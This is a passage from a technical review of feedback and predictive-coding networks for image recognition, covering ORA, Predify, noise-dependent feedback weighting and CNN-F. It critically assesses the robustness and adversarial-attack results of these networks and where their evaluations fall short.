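Because ORA stops when it is confident, the number of passes can serve as its reaction time. Ahn and colleagues selected 480 damaged digits that ORA had classified correctly and grouped them by whether it took one pass, two or three, or four or five. Each of the eight shape corruptions supplied the same number of images to each group, so differences between corruptions could not produce the result. Students then viewed 96 of these images each, pressed a key as soon as they recognised the digit, and typed their answer. The methods section gives 143 participants, which fits the statistical test, but the results section gives 146.

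| Passes ORA needed | Mean human reaction time |
|---|---|
| 1 | 985 ms |
| 2–3 | 1,170 ms |
| 4–5 | 1,265 ms |

People were also most accurate on the images that ORA recognised in one pass. Human and ORA reaction times had a correlation of 0.33 across images, so ORA's passes account for about 11% of the variation in human reaction times. This doesn't establish that people redraw the digit as ORA does, because any network that has difficulty with the same images could produce such a correlation, including a feedforward network whose reaction time is estimated from its confidence. The reaction-time analysis doesn't compare ORA with such a network.

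ORA's errors are often easy to understand. It joined specks of noise into a line and turned a 4 into a 9, and it read a zigzag across a 1 as part of a 7. To find out whether such errors resemble human ones, Ahn and colleagues showed 184 students damaged digits that ORA and the feedforward network had misread differently. The students chose which wrong answer a person would be more likely to give. They favoured ORA's answers for all six corruptions tested, by about two to one for fog. But the experiment measured which errors people find plausible, and people may not make those errors themselves.

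### From digits to photographs

ORA needed substantial changes to work on ImageNet photographs. Ahn and colleagues reduced the 1,000 classes to 16 broad ones, such as dog, car and chair. They replaced the encoder with a ResNet-50 and the decoder with a similar network running in reverse, and enlarged each object slot from 16 to 49 numbers. Backgrounds were a harder problem, because a decoder that reproduced the whole photograph would give a mask that covered everything. So they used a separate segmentation network to outline the object in each training image, and trained ORA to reconstruct only the pixels inside the outline. The reconstructions captured the rough shape of an object but not its texture.

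On ImageNet-C, this version was about as accurate as a feedforward ResNet-50 when the corruption was mild. At higher levels of corruption, it was more than seven points more accurate on average, with gains of up to 35 points for Gaussian noise. The feedforward network did as well or slightly better on some kinds of blur, and better on pixelated images. A mask can remove noise outside the object, but blur and pixelation damage the object itself, so removing the background may not help much.

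These results are less certain than those on digits because limited computing resources allowed only one training run per network. Unlike the feedforward network, ORA also had the advantage of training with the outlines, which marked the object in each photograph. A fairer baseline would train with the same outlines but without feedback. ORA may also have benefited from having more weights (67.1 million, compared with 23.5 million in the baseline).

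ImageNet-C does not test clutter directly, since its photographs usually show one main object. On overlapping digits, ORA named one digit and then looked for the second in the parts of the image that the first did not account for. It did better than an 18-layer feedforward network, but a street scene has many more objects, which vary far more in appearance than digits do.

### The cost of drawing every hypothesis

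Drawing all ten digits in each of three rounds takes 30 drawings per pass, or 150 if ORA uses all five passes. This is manageable because the digit decoder is small. With 16 classes, ORA needs 48 drawings per pass, from a decoder that mirrors a ResNet-50. If each drawing takes about as much computation as running the encoder, each ORA pass takes nearly 50 times the computation of a feedforward pass. With all 1,000 ImageNet classes, it would need 3,000 drawings per pass. A shortlist like the one Wang and colleagues proposed would reduce the computation, with the same risk of leaving out the correct class.

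Reconstructing features instead of pixels takes less computation. Shi, Darrell and Wang (2023), in *Top-Down Visual Attention from Analysis by Synthesis*, did this in a vision transformer, a network that divides an image into patches and relates them to one another using self-attention. After a first pass, their network strengthens the output features that match a target, which can be a class or a sentence. Simple decoders carry the result back to every layer, and a second pass gives the final output. They judged that repeating the process until it settled would take an extremely large amount of computation. They also found that forcing features to be good for reconstruction made them worse for classification, so their reconstruction loss trains only the decoders, whereas ORA's trains the whole network. After training on ImageNet, whose photographs mostly show a single object, Shi, Darrell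 and Wang's network could attend to different objects in a crowded scene.

Reconstruction can also take place within a single layer. In VARS, which Shi, Song and colleagues (2022), in *Visual Attention Emerges from Recurrent Sparse Reconstruction*, also developed for vision transformers, a layer rebuilds its input $x$ from a set of templates by minimising

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\lVert Pu - x\rVert^2 + \lambda\lVert u\rVert_1$$

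The columns of $P$ are the templates, $u$ gives their strengths, and the second term discourages using many at once. The strongest patterns therefore remain, while weak or noisy ones tend to drop out. VARS was more robust than ordinary self-attention on five ImageNet benchmarks of corrupted, adversarial and unusual images. It needs no class hypotheses or drawings. Its loop stays within the layer, so the gain is evidence for lateral recurrence, not for top-down feedback.

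## Predictive feedback added to trained networks

ORA learns to classify and to reconstruct at the same time, so it has to be trained from scratch. In *Predify*, Choksi, Mozafari and colleagues (2021) instead started with networks already trained to classify ImageNet photographs. They added feedback layers that predict each stage's activity from the stage above, and used the prediction errors to adjust the activity over several time steps. They also released a software package, called Predify, for adding such layers to other convolutional networks.

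They worked with VGG-16, which they split into five blocks, and EfficientNetB0, a newer and more accurate network, which they split into eight. They kept the original weights fixed and trained each feedback layer to reconstruct the activity of the block below its own or, for the first block, the image itself. Training used clean, unlabelled photographs, with only one forward pass and one reconstruction per image, so the feedback layers had not been trained on noisy images or in a loop before the tests.

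At time step 0 the network gives the same output as the original, so any later improvement must come from the loop, as with dasNet. The original networks are also reasonably good baselines, which earlier work on predictive coding did not always use. Choksi and colleagues re-ran the code for a network by Wen and colleagues whose loops had seemed to improve accuracy on CIFAR-100 by about ten percentage points. Small changes to the training schedule raised the feedforward baseline from about 60% to 70%, and extra normalisation layers raised it to 72%, matching the looped network.

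### The update rule

Let $h_n(t)$ be the activity of block $n$ at time step $t$. The rule for the next step is

$$h_n(t+1) = w_d\, b_n(t+1) + w_p\, p_n(t) + w_m\, h_n(t) - \alpha\, \nabla E_{n-1}(t)$$

where $w_d$, $w_p$ and $w_m$ add up to 1. The first term is the feedforward drive: $b_n$ is what the original layers compute from the block below, which has just been updated. In the second term, $p_n$ is the prediction that the feedback layer makes from the block above. The third term is a memory of the block's own activity.

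The last term is error correction. $E_{n-1}$ is the mean squared difference between the activity of the block below and block $n$'s prediction of it. The gradient shows how changing each value in block $n$ would change this error, and the rule moves the values in the direction that reduces the error.

The prediction and error terms therefore reduce the same mismatch, but the prediction term changes the lower block and the error term changes the higher one. Suppose a feature in block 1 has a response of 2 and block 2 predicts 1. The prediction term lowers the response in block 1, while the error term changes block 2 so that it predicts something closer to 2.

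Rao and Ballard's 1999 predictive coding model has no feedforward drive after the start, only predictions going down and errors going up. Choksi and colleagues added the drive and found that it made the network more stable. The drive also lets the image keep influencing each response, which would otherwise eventually move all the way to a fixed prediction under the simple predictive rule $h \leftarrow h - \alpha(h-p)$.

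### One step with two settings

Suppose noise has raised a feature's response, so that its drive and its current state are both 2, and the block above predicts 1. Leaving out the error term, the preset weights of Choksi and colleagues (0.8 for the drive, 0.1 for the prediction and 0.1 for memory) give

$$0.8 \times 2 + 0.1 \times 1 + 0.1 \times 2 = 1.9$$

With weights of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.2, the result is

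$$0.3 \times 2 + 0.5 \times 1 + 0.2 \times 2 = 1.5$$

If the drive and prediction stayed the same, further steps would bring the response to about 1.89 with the first setting and 1.38 with the second. Each value is a weighted average of the drive and the prediction, and memory affects only how quickly the response reaches it. In the real network, the drive and prediction also change from step to step because the other blocks are changing.

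Memory alone has no effect, because without the prediction and error terms the drive and the remembered state are identical, and the network repeats its first answer indefinitely. The network also cannot average out the noise, which is the same at every step.

The better feedback strength depends on the image. If the feature's response to a clean version of the image would have been 1, the stronger feedback, which gives 1.5, removes half of the error, and the weaker feedback, which gives 1.9, removes a tenth. But if the image is already clean and 2 is correct, the stronger feedback introduces an error of 0.5 and the weaker feedback an error of 0.1.

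### Gains under noise and losses without it

Choksi and colleagues added Gaussian noise of different strengths to the ImageNet validation photographs and ran both networks for 15 steps with the preset weights. The table shows the percentage of images each network classified correctly.

| Noise (σ) | VGG-16, step 0 | VGG-16, step 15 | EfficientNetB0, step 0 | EfficientNetB0, step 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
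| 0 | 71.63 | 71.47 | 77.29 | 75.35 |
| 0.50 | 35.61 | 38.59 | 57.66 | 56.24 |
| 0.75 | 16.69 | 18.46 | 37.11 | 41.05 |
| 1.00 | 5.59 | 7.05 | 17.03 | 23.59 |

With feedback, VGG-16 gained between 1.5 and 3 percentage points of accuracy at every level of noise and lost almost nothing on clean images. EfficientNetB0 gained more under heavy noise, up to 6.6 points, but lost 1.9 points on clean images and 1.4 at a noise σ of 0.5. The choice of network mattered more than the feedback, since at a σ of 0.5, EfficientNetB0 without feedback was 19 points more accurate than VGG-16 with it.

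Choksi and colleagues tested whether the loop removes noise by comparing each block's activity for a noisy photograph with its activity for the clean original. The two became more similar over the time steps in every block of both networks. They describe this as moving the activity back towards the patterns the network learned from natural images. The reconstructed images also became cleaner, but not in proportion to the gain in accuracy. At a noise level of σ = 1, the reconstruction error fell by 6% in VGG-16 and by less than 1% in EfficientNetB0, although EfficientNetB0's accuracy improved far more. Most of the useful correction in EfficientNetB0 probably changes features that matter for classification but hardly affect the reconstructed pixels.

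### Beyond additive noise

Choksi and colleagues also used a harder test, ImageNet-C, with 19 corruptions, four more than the standard set. With the preset weights, the feedback loop reduced errors on four kinds of noise (Gaussian, shot, impulse and speckle), but the mean corruption error did not improve.

They then tuned the weights for each block, using a few thousand images with Gaussian noise, and tested the result on all 19 corruptions. This time the mean corruption error fell for both networks. In VGG-16, the tuning mainly gave the predictions more weight. Leaving out memory, which affects only the speed, the prediction's share rose from 11% with the preset weights to between 17% and 20% in the first four blocks. The fifth block receives no prediction because there is no block above it.

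The tuned weights helped with other kinds of damage besides the noise used to tune them, which is the study's best evidence that one setting can work for several kinds. They also lowered the mean corruption error of an EfficientNetB0 already trained to be more robust, so feedback and robust training can complement each other.

ResNets were harder to tune. Choksi and colleagues could always make them more robust by choosing the weights separately for each type of noise, but they struggled to find one set of weights that worked for all types.

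### Targeted attacks on selected images

For the adversarial tests, Choksi and colleagues chose 1,000 photographs that the network classified correctly at every time step. The attacks were targeted, meaning they had to produce a particular wrong label. They included the basic iterative method, which repeats FGSM in small steps, and PGD from random starting points. On average, the attacks succeeded less often as the number of time steps increased, although the trend reversed for a few perturbation sizes. EfficientNetB0 also became more resistant to HopSkipJump, a gradient-free attack, on a subset of 100 images, which suggests that misleading gradients were not the only reason for the improvement.

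The gains were small, since an attacker needed only a slightly larger perturbation to succeed as often as before. Choksi and colleagues acknowledge that their networks remain far from the best adversarial defences. The selection of images makes the time steps comparable but somewhat favours the feedback, because it excludes every photograph that the feedback itself causes the network to misclassify. Targeted attacks are harder than attacks that accept any wrong label, so their success rates understate how easily an attacker could cause an error.

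### Letting the noise set the balance

Alamia, Choksi and colleagues (2021), in *On the role of feedback in visual processing*, used the same update rule to study when feedback is useful. They trained the forward and feedback layers on clean images, froze them, and then optimised only the balancing weights, separately for each type and level of noise. The optimisation could set the feedback weight to zero if feedback did not help. In this study β is the weight of the prediction, whereas in *Predify* it is the weight of the drive. A revised version appeared in the journal *Neural Networks* as *On the role of feedback in image recognition under noise* (Alamia, Mozafari and colleagues, 2022).

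The first experiments used a network with three convolutional layers on CIFAR-10. As Gaussian noise or salt-and-pepper noise (random black and white pixels) increased, the best setting gave more weight to the predictions and to error correction. This would be expected if the drive becomes less reliable while the predictions still carry useful information about natural images.

Alamia and colleagues also trained the feedback layers for classification instead of reconstruction. The network again relied more on feedback as noise increased, but it classified noisy images less accurately than the network trained for reconstruction. Feedback trained to predict clean activity seems to correct for noise better than feedback trained to help classify clean images.

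Removing one term at a time showed what each contributed. Without the top-down predictions, accuracy fell at the higher noise levels, especially under Gaussian noise. The optimisation doubled the weight of error correction, but this only partly compensated for the loss.

### What the larger feedforward networks control for

Both versions with feedback were more accurate than four feedforward networks on every type and level of noise. One of the four had the same forward layers as the feedback versions, and the others had larger filters, more feature maps or more layers. The feedforward networks' lower accuracy is therefore unlikely to be due to having too few weights.

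But the comparison is uneven, because Alamia and colleagues trained the feedforward networks only on clean images, whereas they tuned the balancing weights of the feedback networks to the test noise. There are too few of these weights to memorise images, but enough to adapt a network to a particular kind of noise. A fairer control would also give the feedforward networks a few adjustable settings, such as one gain per layer, and tune them on the same noisy images. Without that control, we can't rule out that part of the advantage comes from the tuning.

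### Feedback is most useful in early blocks

The larger networks in the study were a ResNet-18, tested on corrupted CIFAR-100 images, and an EfficientNetB0, tested on noisy ImageNet photographs. When all the ResNet's blocks shared one set of balancing weights, feedback improved accuracy consistently but slightly. With separate weights for each block, the average gain at the highest level of corruption was about 6 percentage points. EfficientNetB0 gained more than 20 points under the heaviest Gaussian noise and more than 15 under the heaviest salt-and-pepper noise.

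These gains are much larger than those with Predify's preset weights, but they required a new setting for each condition. The ResNet alone needed 95 separate optimisations, one for each of five levels of 19 corruptions. The results show how much the feedback can help when the balance is right, but they don't measure its benefit on an unfamiliar image.

In both networks, the predictions had the most weight in the first or second block and almost none in the last ones. Yang and colleagues found that noise disturbs later layers more than early ones, so an early correction may prevent some of the later disturbance. Lindsay and Miller found that attention to a category, by contrast, worked best in late layers. Predictive feedback restores typical activity whatever the class, while attention strengthens features that distinguish a particular class, which are easier to identify late in the network.

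### Why error correction did not help against attacks

Alamia and colleagues also tested their small network against targeted attacks using the basic iterative method and PGD from random starting points. They set the balancing weights by hand, ran every version for ten time steps and measured the median size of the perturbation needed for an attack to succeed. Two versions used predictions without error correction. One weighted the drive, prediction and memory equally, and the other used the weights from the example above (0.3, 0.5 and 0.2). Fooling either version took larger perturbations than fooling the feedforward network.

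Error correction without predictions gave no such protection, and adding it to the versions with predictions made them slightly less robust. Alamia and colleagues suggest that prediction errors emphasise the perturbation, which the feedback layers have not learned to account for. Both terms reduce the mismatch between prediction and activity, but the prediction term moves the perturbed activity towards something more typical, whereas the error term changes the higher block to match the perturbed activity, which helps the attacker.

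Error correction had nevertheless received more weight as random noise increased. Unlike an adversarial perturbation, random noise mostly cancels out when a higher block combines many values, so the remaining errors may still contain useful information about the object. The best balance for noise is therefore not necessarily the best for an attack. Alamia and colleagues see their result as consistent with that of CNN-F, which uses a different form of generative feedback, but the support is limited because they used a small network on CIFAR-10 and hand-picked weights.

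### Longer feedback connections in a grasping network

In Predify, each block receives predictions only from the block directly above. Many feedback connections in the brain skip several areas. *Predictive coding explains asymmetric connectivity in the brain* (Khan, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) used a modified version of Predify to test whether longer connections work better. Its networks took a colour image and a depth image of an object and produced maps showing how a robot hand could grasp it. For every pixel, the maps gave the position, angle and size of a nearby grasp and a score for its quality.

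Khan and colleagues trained a shorter and a longer network on clean images, froze them and added a single working feedback loop. "Short" feedback came from the next block, "medium" feedback from two blocks up, and so on. They then added Gaussian noise and measured how much the mean squared error of the maps changed over 15 steps.

Medium-range feedback reduced the error most on average in both networks, but the best range depended on the noise. With feedback to the first block, for example, short-range connections did best on clean images, and in the shorter network, long-range connections did best under heavy noise. Among medium-range connections, those nearest the input helped most, which fits Alamia and colleagues' finding about early blocks. Khan and colleagues suggest that predictions from the next block lack context, while those from much higher blocks are too abstract to correct details.

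They also explain why feedback slightly worsens results on clean images. A feedback layer never reconstructs the activity below it perfectly, so some error remains even when the image is clean. The loop keeps correcting this error, which gradually moves the activity towards an average pattern.

However, the improvement did not carry over to the usual measure of success in robotic grasping, which checks whether at least one grasp extracted from the maps overlaps sufficiently with a correct grasp. Neither the range nor the source of the feedback had a clear effect on this measure, and feedback sometimes made the results worse. Khan and colleagues argue that the measure is too coarse for their aim of modelling how the brain represents possible grasps before choosing one. That aim is reasonable, but squared error also favours cautious, averaged maps. If feedback moves the activity towards an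 average pattern, it could reduce the squared error without making the best grasp better.

The comparison between ranges has other weaknesses. All the ranges in an experiment shared the same balancing weights, which may have suited one range better than the others, and their feedback layers differed in size. Nearly all the differences were statistically significant, but the tests compared results across more than 9,000 images, not across independently trained networks. When the feedback came from a fixed block and only its destination varied, the feedback's range accounted for 1% or less of the remaining variation. The study supports the finding that predictive feedback can reduce the effect of noise, but it is weak evidence for an ideal range.

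### Setting the balance without knowing the noise

A network in use receives one image at a time, without information about the type or amount of noise in it. The optimisation by Alamia and colleagues used that information, along with correct class labels for the noisy images. Someone with this information could also train the network on similar noise or remove the noise before classification, so feedback would have to compete with these simpler methods.

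Predify's preset weights suggest that, without any tuning, feedback gains a few points on additive noise but lowers accuracy on clean images in the more accurate network. Weights chosen for the worst conditions would do the most harm to clean images, as in the example with 1.9 and 1.5.

Statistics offers a principle for choosing the weights automatically. The precision of an estimate is 1 divided by its variance. The best way to combine two independent, unbiased estimates, in this case the drive $b$ and the prediction $p$, is to weight each by its precision $\pi$:

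$$h = \frac{\pi_b\, b + \pi_p\, p}{\pi_b + \pi_p}$$

If the drive has a variance of 1 and the prediction a variance of 4, the drive gets 80% of the weight, so a drive of 2 and a prediction of 1 combine to 1.8. If noise raises the variance of the drive to 4, the weights become equal and the result is 1.5. A network that could estimate these variances from the image would rely more on feedback when the drive was noisier. Attention may do something similar in the brain, and Alamia and colleagues propose an attention mechanism that sets the balancing weights from the input.

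*Closed-form predictive coding via hierarchical Gaussian filters* (Baskakovs, Enevoldsen and colleagues, 2026) reports that deep predictive coding networks almost always fix the precision at 1. Baskakovs and colleagues built networks that estimate it as they run, but the estimate responds to surprising input only if each unit has an additional connection that tracks how large its errors have been. Without these connections, the precision settles at a level that depends on the network's structure, not on how good its predictions are. The main experiments on speed and accuracy left these connections out and used small, fully connected networks and ordinary pictures of clothes, so they don't test whether the network would rely more on its predictions when an image is noisy.

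Sagar, Chen and Chan (2025), in *DMPCN*, use a learned gate that adjusts the strength of the feedback for each image. With $e$ for a block's prediction error and $u$ for the correction that the feedback proposes, the new activity is

$$h \leftarrow h + m \odot u \qquad\quad m = \sigma(M * e)$$

where $M$ is a set of learned filters and $\sigma$ is the sigmoid function. A gate near 0 blocks the correction, and a gate near 1 lets it through. No one has to specify the noise in advance. But a large error can mean either that the image is damaged or that a clean object looks unusual, and training on ordinary images gives the gate little reason to learn the difference.

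On corrupted CIFAR-10 images, the gated network was better calibrated than both a feedforward network and a conventional predictive coding network, meaning its confidence was closer to its accuracy. Sagar and colleagues do not report accuracy on these images, and a well-calibrated network can still be wrong often. On clean CIFAR-100 images, their nine-layer network scored 74.84%, compared with 62.17% for its feedforward counterpart. Given the problem with Wen and colleagues' baseline, a difference this large is a reason to check how well the feedforward network was trained.

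*Deep Feedback Models* instead trains the feedback and forward layers together. It reduces the size of the updates at each of five steps so that the activity settles, using the same fixed schedule for clean and noisy images. Noise was also present during training, so the network could adapt to it through its weights, and the problem of unfamiliar noise remains.

*GASPnet* (2025) describes a network that improved under noise without being trained on it. It gives its units phases, like those of waves, and synchronises them according to agreement across the network, instead of correcting prediction errors. On images of two handwritten digits, it was about as accurate as a feedforward network with the same number of weights when there was little noise, and became more accurate than that network after a few time steps under heavier noise. The digits did not overlap, so the task was far simpler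 than recognising the ImageNet photographs used to test Predify.

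## CNN-F, generative feedback against adversarial attacks

Predify's feedback layers have their own weights, which Choksi and colleagues trained separately from the classifier. CNN-F (convolutional neural network with feedback) uses the same weights in both directions. The feedforward pass turns an image into a label, and the feedback pass turns the label into the features that an image with that label should have. In *Neural Networks with Recurrent Generative Feedback*, Huang, Gornet and colleagues (2020) repeat the two passes to bring the label and the features into agreement. They mainly ask whether this protects the network against adversarial perturbations.

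### Self-consistency

A label alone is not enough to generate an image. "Shirt", for example, leaves open whether the sleeves are long or short. CNN-F therefore also has a hidden variable for every feature at every position, which works like a switch: 1 lets the feature through and 0 removes it. With $g(\ell)$ for the generated maps at layer $\ell$ and $z(\ell)$ for the switches, the maps one layer down are

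$$g(\ell-1) = W(\ell)^{\mathsf T} * \big(z(\ell)\odot g(\ell)\big)$$

where $W(\ell)^{\mathsf T}$ stands for the forward layer's filters applied in reverse. The process starts from the label and stops at an early layer $k$. Its result, $g(k)$, is a prediction of $h$, the features at that layer.

A label $\hat y$, a set of features $\hat h$ and a set of switches $\hat z$ are self-consistent if each is the most probable one given the other two:

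$$\hat y = \arg\max_y\, p(y\mid\hat h,\hat z) \qquad \hat h = \arg\max_h\, p(h\mid\hat y,\hat z) \qquad \hat z = \arg\max_z\, p(z\mid\hat h,\hat y)$$

The generated features should also be close to those of the actual image. Suppose a perturbation makes the network mistake a pair of trousers for a dress. The features generated from "dress" have no gap between the legs, so they don't match the image well. Further passes might then raise the score for "trousers" until the label and the generated features are consistent with the image.

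This does not always work, because a wrong label can also be self-consistent. If the features and switches have moved far enough towards those of a dress, "dress" is the most probable label for them. Improving the label, features and switches one at a time leads to a nearby solution, which may not be the best one.

Huang and colleagues prove that an ordinary convolutional network can compute the most probable label under this generative model if it uses modified versions of two standard operations. The proof assumes that all classes are equally common and that the generated features always have the same overall length, which the network can ensure by rescaling them. It also assumes that a normalising constant in the formula for the switches is the same for every class.

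### One iteration

The first pass is the same as in a feedforward network. The first $k$ layers extract the features $h$, and the remaining layers produce the initial switches and a score for each class. The feedback then starts from all the class scores, not just the winning label. If "dress" scores only slightly higher than "trousers", both contribute to the generated features.

The network next moves its features part of the way towards the generated ones:

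$$\hat h \leftarrow \hat h + \eta\,\big(g(k) - \hat h\big)$$

This is the simple predictive coding rule again, with $\eta$ as the step size. An $\eta$ of 1 would replace the features entirely, but Huang and colleagues found that smaller steps made training easier and the network more robust.

The corrected features then go up through the later layers, and the network moves each layer's activity towards its prediction by the same rule. On this pass it also uses the two modified operations. An ordinary ReLU passes positive responses and sets negative ones to zero. Its replacement, AdaReLU, depends on the sign of the feedback. With $f$ for the forward response and $g$ for the feedback at the same position,

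$$\text{AdaReLU}(f) = \begin{cases}\max(f, 0) & \text{if } g \ge 0\\ \max(-f, 0) & \text{if } g < 0\end{cases}$$

| Forward response | Feedback | ReLU | AdaReLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | −1 | 2 | 0 |
| −2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| −2 | −1 | 0 | 2 |

A response passes only if it has the same sign as the feedback, and its switch is then set to 1. In the last row, the proof requires −2, so the published formula seems to lack a minus sign. AdaPool modifies max pooling in a similar way, keeping the largest value in a patch where the feedback is zero or positive and the smallest where it is negative. The pass produces new class scores and switches, and the next iteration starts from these.

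CNN-F uses the image only to compute the starting features, whereas Predify feeds it in again at every time step, so each CNN-F iteration can take the network further from the image. The step size limits this drift. With an $\eta$ of 0.1 and a fixed prediction, the features keep 81% of their original weight after two iterations, so the correction is small. It also never reaches the layers below $k$. The correction depends on class scores and switches from the attacked image, so the prediction may contain part of the perturbation.

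### Robustness without adversarial training

Huang and colleagues first trained a CNN-F with two convolutional layers and one fully connected layer. They used clean images from Fashion-MNIST, a set of small grey-scale pictures of clothes, shoes and bags in ten classes. They trained the network to give correct labels at every iteration and to reduce the differences between generated and actual features.

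CNN-F was more accurate than a plain convolutional network under both FGSM and a 40-step PGD attack. Training with more iterations increased the advantage. In a network trained with five iterations, accuracy under attack also rose over those iterations, and it rose most for large perturbations.

These results depend on how the attack handles the feedback loop. Huang and colleagues tried two methods. In the first-pass attack, they computed a perturbation that misleads the first pass, then tested whether it still worked after the loop had run. In the end-to-end attack, they followed the gradient back from the final output through every iteration. They report accuracy under the first-pass attack because the end-to-end attack was weaker.

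Attacking only the first pass tends to exaggerate the benefit of the feedback loop. The perturbation is designed for that pass, so it should do the most damage there. Later passes compute a slightly different function, and the network may recover some correct labels for that reason alone, just as adversarial images often lose some of their effect on another network. Rising accuracy over the iterations therefore doesn't establish that the feedback removes the perturbation.

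The end-to-end attack should avoid this problem, since it targets the final output. It should also be at least as strong as the first-pass attack, because it could use any perturbation that the first-pass attack finds. If it does worse, its search must have missed more effective perturbations.

The appendix gives two reasons for this. The unrolled loop is several times deeper than the plain network, which makes the gradient harder to follow, and AdaReLU and AdaPool are not differentiable. For example, AdaReLU passes on a forward response of 2 unchanged when the feedback is slightly above zero, but outputs 0 when the feedback is slightly below. Small changes in the feedback that don't reverse its sign have no effect, so the gradient is zero and doesn't show the attacker that reversing the sign would change the result.

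Huang and colleagues therefore replaced these operations with smooth approximations when calculating the gradient, a technique from *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018). But an approximate gradient can point in the wrong direction, and the errors can build up over several iterations, so gradient obfuscation remains possible. One of the two attacks on CNN-F therefore ignores the feedback loop, and the other may use an inaccurate gradient through it. The network's accuracy under the best possible attack is at most the lower of the two results, and could be much lower.

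### What the feedback does to the image

To test whether the feedback loop restores attacked images, Huang and colleagues plotted the direction in which it moved points around one Fashion-MNIST image. The arrows crossed class boundaries and pointed towards the original image. Huang and colleagues also published examples of repaired images, and Huang, Yu and colleagues include digits with random noise and dotted lines in slides on the same work. Huang, Dai and colleagues had already reported in *Brain-Inspired Robust Vision Using Convolutional Neural Networks with Feedback* (2019) that an earlier CNN-F could restore degraded images with negligible artefacts.

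One reviewer, in comments NeurIPS (2020) published with the paper, pointed out that selected examples are weak evidence. Another asked whether the network would also "restore" contours that were never there, as people do when they see a triangle between three notched discs. A generative model that fills in what usually belongs to a class could well do this, and the examples don't rule it out.

### Results with adversarial training

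Huang and colleagues then combined CNN-F with adversarial training. They used a seven-layer network with one feedback iteration for Fashion-MNIST and a 40-layer WideResNet with two for CIFAR-10. In the WideResNet, feedback goes back only as far as the output of the fifth block. Each block has two convolutional layers, so roughly the first quarter of the network receives no feedback.

The adversarial images for training came from a seven-step PGD attack on the network's first pass. The network was trained to label both clean and adversarial images correctly, and to generate features from each adversarial image that matched those of the clean original.

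The tests also include two attacks that do not need gradients from CNN-F. The transfer attack uses adversarial images computed on the plain network. SPSA shifts all the pixels at random by small amounts, shifts them the opposite way, and compares the two outputs to estimate which direction increases the loss. The first table gives the accuracy on CIFAR-10 at an ε of 8/255, averaged over three training runs. CNN-F can take its answer from the last iteration or average the class scores over all iterations.

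| CIFAR-10 | Plain network | CNN-F, last iteration | CNN-F, average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean images | 79.09% | 78.68% | 80.27% |
| PGD, first pass | 42.31% | 48.90% | 48.72% |
| PGD, end-to-end | 42.31% | 49.35% | 55.02% |
| SPSA, first pass | 66.61% | 68.75% | 71.56% |
| SPSA, end-to-end | 66.61% | 51.46% | 58.83% |
| Transfer | – | 66.19% | 67.09% |
| Lowest | 42.31% | 48.90% | 48.72% |

The plain network has only one pass, so the first-pass and end-to-end attacks on it are the same. On Fashion-MNIST, with an ε of 0.1, the results were closer together:

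| Fashion-MNIST | Plain network | CNN-F, last iteration | CNN-F, average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean images | 89.97% | 89.87% | 89.77% |
| PGD, first pass | 77.09% | 79.19% | 79.55% |
| PGD, end-to-end | 77.09% | 78.34% | 79.89% |
| SPSA, first pass | 87.33% | 87.10% | 88.27% |
| SPSA, end-to-end | 87.33% | 87.33% | 88.23% |
| Transfer | – | 82.76% | 83.15% |
| Lowest | 77.09% | 78.34% | 79.55% |

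Going by the lowest figures, CNN-F gained about 6.5 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and between 1.3 and 2.5 on Fashion-MNIST over a network that already had adversarial training, which is a much harder baseline to beat than an undefended network. Accuracy on clean images barely changed.

### The loop as a new point of attack

The SPSA results on CIFAR-10 cast doubt on the larger gain. When SPSA targeted the first pass, CNN-F did slightly better than the plain network. When it targeted the final output, CNN-F's accuracy fell to between 51.46% and 58.83%, 8 to 15 points below the plain network. Both tests used the same network and type of attack, so the difference comes from giving the attacker access to the loop. Even a crude search like SPSA can evidently find perturbations that cause more errors after the loop than in the first pass.

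PGD should have been able to exploit them as well, because it was far stronger than SPSA on the plain network, where accuracy was 42.31% under PGD and 66.61% under SPSA. Yet switching the attack's target from the first pass to the final output reduced accuracy at CNN-F's last iteration by 17 points with SPSA and not at all with PGD. The most likely reason is that PGD's gradients through the loop were poor.

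If PGD had gained as much from targeting the loop as SPSA did, CNN-F's accuracy would have fallen to about 32% for the last iteration and 36% for the average, both below the plain network's 42.31%. This extrapolation from one attack to another is rough, and SPSA's results varied by more than three points between training runs. Still, the unmeasured weakness could be large enough to cancel the whole gain.

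Results for other versions of the network, in Huang and colleagues' appendix, provide more direct evidence that the end-to-end attack failed. In one version, the feedback reached further down, stopping after three blocks instead of five. With averaged scores, its accuracy was 67.44% under end-to-end PGD but 45.61% under first-pass PGD. So for at least a fifth of the test images, the end-to-end search missed a successful perturbation within the permitted range. The gap narrowed as the loop became shorter, as expected if the approximated operations were obstructing the gradient.

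Huang and colleagues see the difference between the two attacks as a possible advantage. They argue that an attacker without access to the network's intermediate outputs can only attack end-to-end, so a user might prefer a version that does well against that attack. But anyone who has the weights can run the first pass separately. An attacker without the weights cannot run PGD directly and would use something like SPSA, and the plain network did better than CNN-F against SPSA on CIFAR-10.

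The share of images classified correctly under every attack can also be lower than the lowest figure in each column. If one attack fools a network on images 1 to 50 out of 100 and another on images 31 to 80, accuracy is 50% under either attack alone but 20% against an attacker who can try both. CNN-F was tested against five attacks that work in different ways, so its accuracy against an attacker who can choose among them for each image is probably below 48.90%. The plain network was tested against only PGD and SPSA, so its accuracy might fall less by this measure.

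On Fashion-MNIST, SPSA was no more effective against the loop than against the first pass, and end-to-end PGD was slightly stronger than first-pass PGD for the last iteration. These results show no comparable warning sign, but the gain is small and the loop ran only once.

### The plain network's training

Huang and colleagues trained CNN-F on both clean and adversarial images. They contrast this with standard adversarial training but do not specify whether they trained the plain network on the same mixture. If they did not, the comparison tests the training method as well as the feedback loop.

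The mixture itself probably doesn't explain the gain in robustness. On CIFAR-10 the loss on clean images had a weight of only 0.05, compared with 1 for adversarial images. Raising the weight to 0.5 increased clean accuracy from 78.68% to 82.14% but reduced the lowest accuracy under attack from 48.90% to 45.98%. More emphasis on clean images made CNN-F less robust, so a plain network trained only on adversarial images should not have been at a disadvantage under attack. (The appendix gives one iteration for this comparison, although the row for 0.05 is identical to the two-iteration result in the main table, so the effect of the weight is somewhat uncertain.)

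The main table uses the settings with the highest minimum accuracy of those listed, but this selection can explain only part of the gain. Even the least robust version in the appendix had a minimum accuracy of 44.60%, 2.3 points above the plain network's.

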